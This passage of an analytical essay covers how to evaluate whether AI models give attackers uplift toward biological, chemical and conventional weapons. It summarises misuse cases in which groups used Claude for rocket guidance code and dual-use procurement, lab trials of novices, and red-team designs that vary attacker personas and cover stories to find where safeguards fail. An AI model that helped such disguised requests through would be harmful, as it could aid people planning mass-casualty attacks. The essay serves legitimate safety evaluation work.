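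These scientists are very different from the novice with a grudge who appears in many tests. Anthropic argues that openly malicious requests often come from unsophisticated people, while more capable people make requests that look beneficial. Some may not know what their work is for. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Someone in that position wouldn't need a cover story, because they would sincerely believe the innocent explanation.

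A profile built from these cases would be biased toward people who evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions, because several of the accounts were found partly through that evasion. When it checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Nobody can calculate the risk of an attack from these numbers, because none of the cases shows what happened after the research.

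The six conventional weapons cases reached later stages of the pathway. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic found no evidence of a working weapon. Governments and United Nations panels have usually reconstructed such programmes from recovered hardware, so an AI company's records add evidence about a much earlier stage.

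The people in the four weapons development cases already had the relevant expertise and access to the hardware, so these cases can't show whether AI would let somebody with neither build a weapon.

### Scripting a crime that nobody has committed

An analyst can begin with the script of a similar crime and change whatever doesn't fit. For a biological attack, the analyst can draw on the few known attempts and on criminologists' scripts of illegal drug manufacture, in which offenders must also obtain restricted materials, find somewhere private to work and avoid attention. The drug scripts help with those stages but not with the motive or the delivery, since drug makers have willing customers.

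The analyst then works backwards from the goal. Dehghanniri borrows a test from software engineering, where a list of requirements is complete if meeting all of them is enough to achieve the goal. If the goal of the treasurer fraud is spendable money, the analyst can use this test to find, without any new case, that Cisco Talos's script lacks a step for moving the money.

As in an ordinary script, the analyst records each requirement separately from the usual way of meeting it. A biological attack requires someone to do the laboratory work, but that person might be the attacker, a recruit or an employee who doesn't know the purpose, even if past cases show only one of these.

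Published research can supply ideas about crimes that don't exist yet. In *A Systematic Review of the Criminogenic Potential of Synthetic Biology*, Elgabry, Nesbeth and Johnson (2020) searched for crimes that engineered biology could make possible, so that prevention could start early. According to a later review, *Cyber-biological convergence*, they began with 794 articles, found 15 that described a relevant threat, and identified eight types of crime that might emerge within five to ten years, including genetic blackmail and illegal gene editing. Only about 2% of the articles were relevant, so the forecast depends on the imagination of a few authors, but it can be checked in about 2030, when the ten years end.

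Finally, experts criticise the draft step by step. They may say that a step is unnecessary, harder than it looks, or can be done another way. Sinha and colleagues advise red teams to consult chemists or virologists about AI-assisted weapons. Specialists in terrorism and policing should also take part, since a virologist may know little about how plots are discovered. One of the Chinese weapons developers used a similar method, repeatedly telling Claude to play a hostile expert and criticise a proposal.

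A script made in this way is still partly guesswork, as a persona is, but each guess belongs to a particular stage. A persona such as "an embittered laboratory technician" combines assumptions about skill, access, money and motive, so if the test produces a harmless result, nobody can tell which assumption mattered. The table shows how an analyst could separate the assumptions for a biological attack by a novice.

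| Stage | Assumption | Safe way to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | AI can help a novice write a workable plan | Experts grade plans without knowing who had AI |
| Getting materials and equipment | Suppliers would turn away an unqualified buyer | Agreed audits of suppliers |
| Laboratory work | Written advice can't replace practice | A trial with safer substitute tasks |
| Delivery | A plan that looks sound would also work | Past attempts and expert judgement |
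| Avoiding detection | Somebody would notice the preparations | Studies of plots that failed |

Multiplying the chances of passing each stage gives the chance of completing the whole attack, as with the barriers to the treasurer fraud. If one estimate is wrong, the team can replace it and recalculate while keeping the others. Some stages, such as delivering a weapon, will never have a good estimate because nobody can ethically test them.

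### What happens when novices try the laboratory work

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption about laboratory work directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. Nobody taught them the procedures, and the AI models ran without their usual safety filters.

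Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant in the full comparison. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

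Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the full set of core tasks as its most demanding measure. Such a measure can hide improvements in individual stages. Suppose a novice has a 40% chance of passing each of three stages, and so a 6.4% chance of passing all three. If AI raised each chance to 50%, the chance of passing all three would almost double, to 12.5%. In groups of this size, that would mean about ten successes instead of five, a difference that a single trial could easily miss. The results for smaller steps do suggest some benefit, as the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored.

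The gap was much wider for work on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology problems. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. Accuracy on problems and success in a laboratory are different measures, but a script that treated "biology" as one stage would miss the difference in how much AI helped with computer work and laboratory work.

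*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the laboratory trial by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, found that novices failed partly because they chose the wrong materials or methods, not only because they lacked practical skill. In one task, participants had to choose materials before doing any practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right ones, but many had also requested wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 used the right materials with a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 succeeded.

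Twelve is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29. The second figure makes the practical work look like much less of an obstacle and the AI's advice look worse. The 41% may be too favourable, because people who chose well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, the SecureBio and RAND researchers say the models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. A new trial could therefore find more uplift even if novices' practical skills were the same.

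*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that attackers' inexperience is a weak defence, because the simplest route to biological harm needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since nine of the 153 novices completed the core tasks without a teacher. But it gave everyone a fully equipped laboratory, so it didn't test whether an attacker could find one, pay for it and avoid suspicion.

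The trial also showed that experts can predict badly when they have no precedents. Before it ended, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). METR (2026), whose account comes from one of the trial's organisers, says the outcome surprised most of them and several people lowered their estimates of the current risk. A script whose numbers all came from such experts would probably have overstated how much AI could help novices in 2025.

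The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with some university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. METR says that AI's help to expert teams will be much harder to study, since experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define. Trials have therefore studied the group best represented in Anthropic's biological cases the least.

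### When one agent carries out several stages

A script with separate stages may go out of date if an AI agent does several of them at once. In Anthropic's hacking cases, agents often did most of the attack while people chose the targets. A script that assigns the research, the break-in and the theft to three specialists would overstate how many people such an attack needs.

Weapons programmes have merged less. The table divides the work in the conventional-weapons cases.

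| Stage | What AI did | What it couldn't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Research, specifications, simulations | The decision to build a weapon |
| Software | Writing, testing and reviewing code | The purpose and the equipment it ran on |
| Procurement | Finding suppliers, drafting emails and tenders | Money, cooperative dealers, transport |
| Building and testing | Analysing a failed test | Hardware and a place to fire it |

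The Yemeni group had one copy of Claude write code, another do research and a third review the code. The design and software stages had almost merged. Procurement still depended on people. A Russian buyer automated much of the paperwork for goods with both civilian and military uses, but somebody still had to sell and ship them. This activity was especially hard to detect because each request looked like normal commerce.

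Human experts may become less necessary at some of these stages. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that models could do some military and intelligence tasks that previously only a few highly trained people could do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that agents have outperformed typical experts on certain design and automation tasks in biology.

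Agents are less good at directing a series of experiments. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the criteria. The test may be too strict, because the criteria reflect what the laboratory decided, and another choice might have worked too. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge to choose better. An experienced biologist could supply such hints but a novice probably couldn't, so for now an agent may add more to an expert's work than to a beginner's.

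An analyst can check whether an old script is still valid by asking, at each boundary between stages, whether anyone other than the agent has to act there. If nobody does, the stages should be merged, and a tester should let the agent attempt the whole merged stage. If a supplier, a bank or a courier has to act, the stages remain separate.

Merging stages also changes who can stop the crime. An offender in a group of five has four accomplices who might talk, quit or make a mistake. If each had an independent 5% chance of giving the plot away, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 19%. Replacing them with an agent would remove that risk, but the agent's provider might then see work that the group had divided among five people. A weekly review of accounts would be too late to stop an agent that finishes in an afternoon.

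### What imagination adds

A script derived from a goal can be logically complete and still describe only one type of offender. Personas help testers find the others. A tester might invent a biologist from a neighbouring field, a student who is showing off, or an employee who has been misled about a project, and then ask what each would do differently at each stage. The personas don't need to represent common types of offender.

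The misled employee would ask for help honestly and might supply real institutional details. The student might ask reckless questions with no intention of acting on them. A safeguard that relies on signs of malice could miss the employee and report the student. Neither person is likely to appear on criminal forums, because neither thinks of the work as a crime.

Inventing a character can also show that the script starts in the wrong place. A novice begins by looking for information and equipment, while a scientist in a state laboratory may already have the equipment, the materials and a salary. Giving both the same sequence of prompts would test the scientist on stages they can skip.

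A vivid persona is not evidence that such a person exists, and a team can invent frightening characters faster than it can test them. The team can limit this by keeping a persona only if it changes something in the script, such as a requirement, an alternative route or the way the offender asks for help. A different hobby or childhood is not enough by itself. The team should also label the persona as invented and not assign it a probability until there is some evidence for one.

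### Combining profiles, scripts and personas

The closest example of a combined approach is *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights studied chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They gave each of 527 non-experts a fixed imaginary budget, $7,500 for most scenarios and $75,000 for the nuclear one, and a one-page attacker profile based on real types of offender, including a life history, a motive and a path to extremism. The participants planned an attack stage by stage but did not carry out any part of it.

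Some participants planned with a model that Amazon had not yet released, and others used an ordinary search engine. A third group planned without the model and then used it to revise their plans. This let the researchers measure how much the model helped in creating a plan separately from how much it helped in improving one. Sixty-seven experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used AI. Technical specialists judged the science, and specialists in terrorism or policing judged whether the attacker would get caught.

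| Type of threat | AI-assisted work rated expert-level | Lowest average estimate of successful delivery | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

The chemical results show why answer quality and uplift need separate scores. Experts rated the model's instructions highly, but the plans made with the model didn't improve enough on those made with a search engine to count as material uplift. A judge who read only the model's answers would have rated the chemical and radiological threats about equally.

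Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. This rule reduces false alarms, but it may also exclude real help. For example, the chemical plans improved operationally when participants revised them with AI, but that improvement didn't qualify as material. For a crime that could kill many people, a developer might accept more false alarms to miss less real help.

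The choice of comparison also determines what a study measures. Amazon's control group had a search engine, so its study measures what the model adds to public information. The AI developer Reflection compared its new model with Kimi K3, an existing one, in a small trial described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). That comparison measures what releasing another model adds when offenders can already use a rival. Reflection says that its result isn't statistically significant and that the trial covered one pathogen and no laboratory work.

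The Amazon study used personas to help participants take an attacker's point of view, but it didn't vary them within a type of threat. The chemical, biological and radiological scenarios all had a lone attacker from the "incel" movement, whose members resent women over their own lack of sexual relationships. The scenarios also fixed the weapon and target in advance. The results therefore can't show whether AI would have given a different attacker more help or changed the choice of weapon.

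A fuller procedure would start with several profiles built from evidence, such as the lone extremist and the state-funded scientist. The team would write one script of requirements and mark where each profile enters it. Then it would use personas to vary behaviour within each stage while keeping the stage's goal the same. One persona might state the purpose openly, another give a cover story, and a third sincerely believe the purpose is harmless. The team should probably vary how the purpose is presented first, because in the fraud test by Mai and colleagues, disguising the purpose had far more effect than changing the attacker's skill. If one persona gets help that the others don't, the team knows at which stage the safeguard failed.

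The last part is revision. Attacks are too rare to provide much data, so the team also has to learn from failed plots, banned accounts and trials. Suppose that experts think one novice in ten will pass a stage, and the team gives this opinion the weight of 20 observations. If 12 of 30 people in a trial then pass, the new estimate is

(2 + 12) ÷ (20 + 30) = 28%

If the team had given the experts' opinion the weight of 200 observations, the estimate would have risen only to 14%. The experts predicted the laboratory trial poorly, so a low weight seems wiser. The team should also choose the weight before it sees the results, because otherwise it can pick whichever weight preserves its original opinion.

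Trials soon go out of date. Four new leading models appeared while the laboratory trial was running. METR recommends repeating such trials about every six months and using quicker tests for models released in between. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, so most developers would probably have to share the work. The planning tests are less expensive and easier to repeat. Amazon strengthened its model's safeguards after the radiological result, and the model no longer exceeded the limits when Gupta and colleagues retested it by the same criteria.
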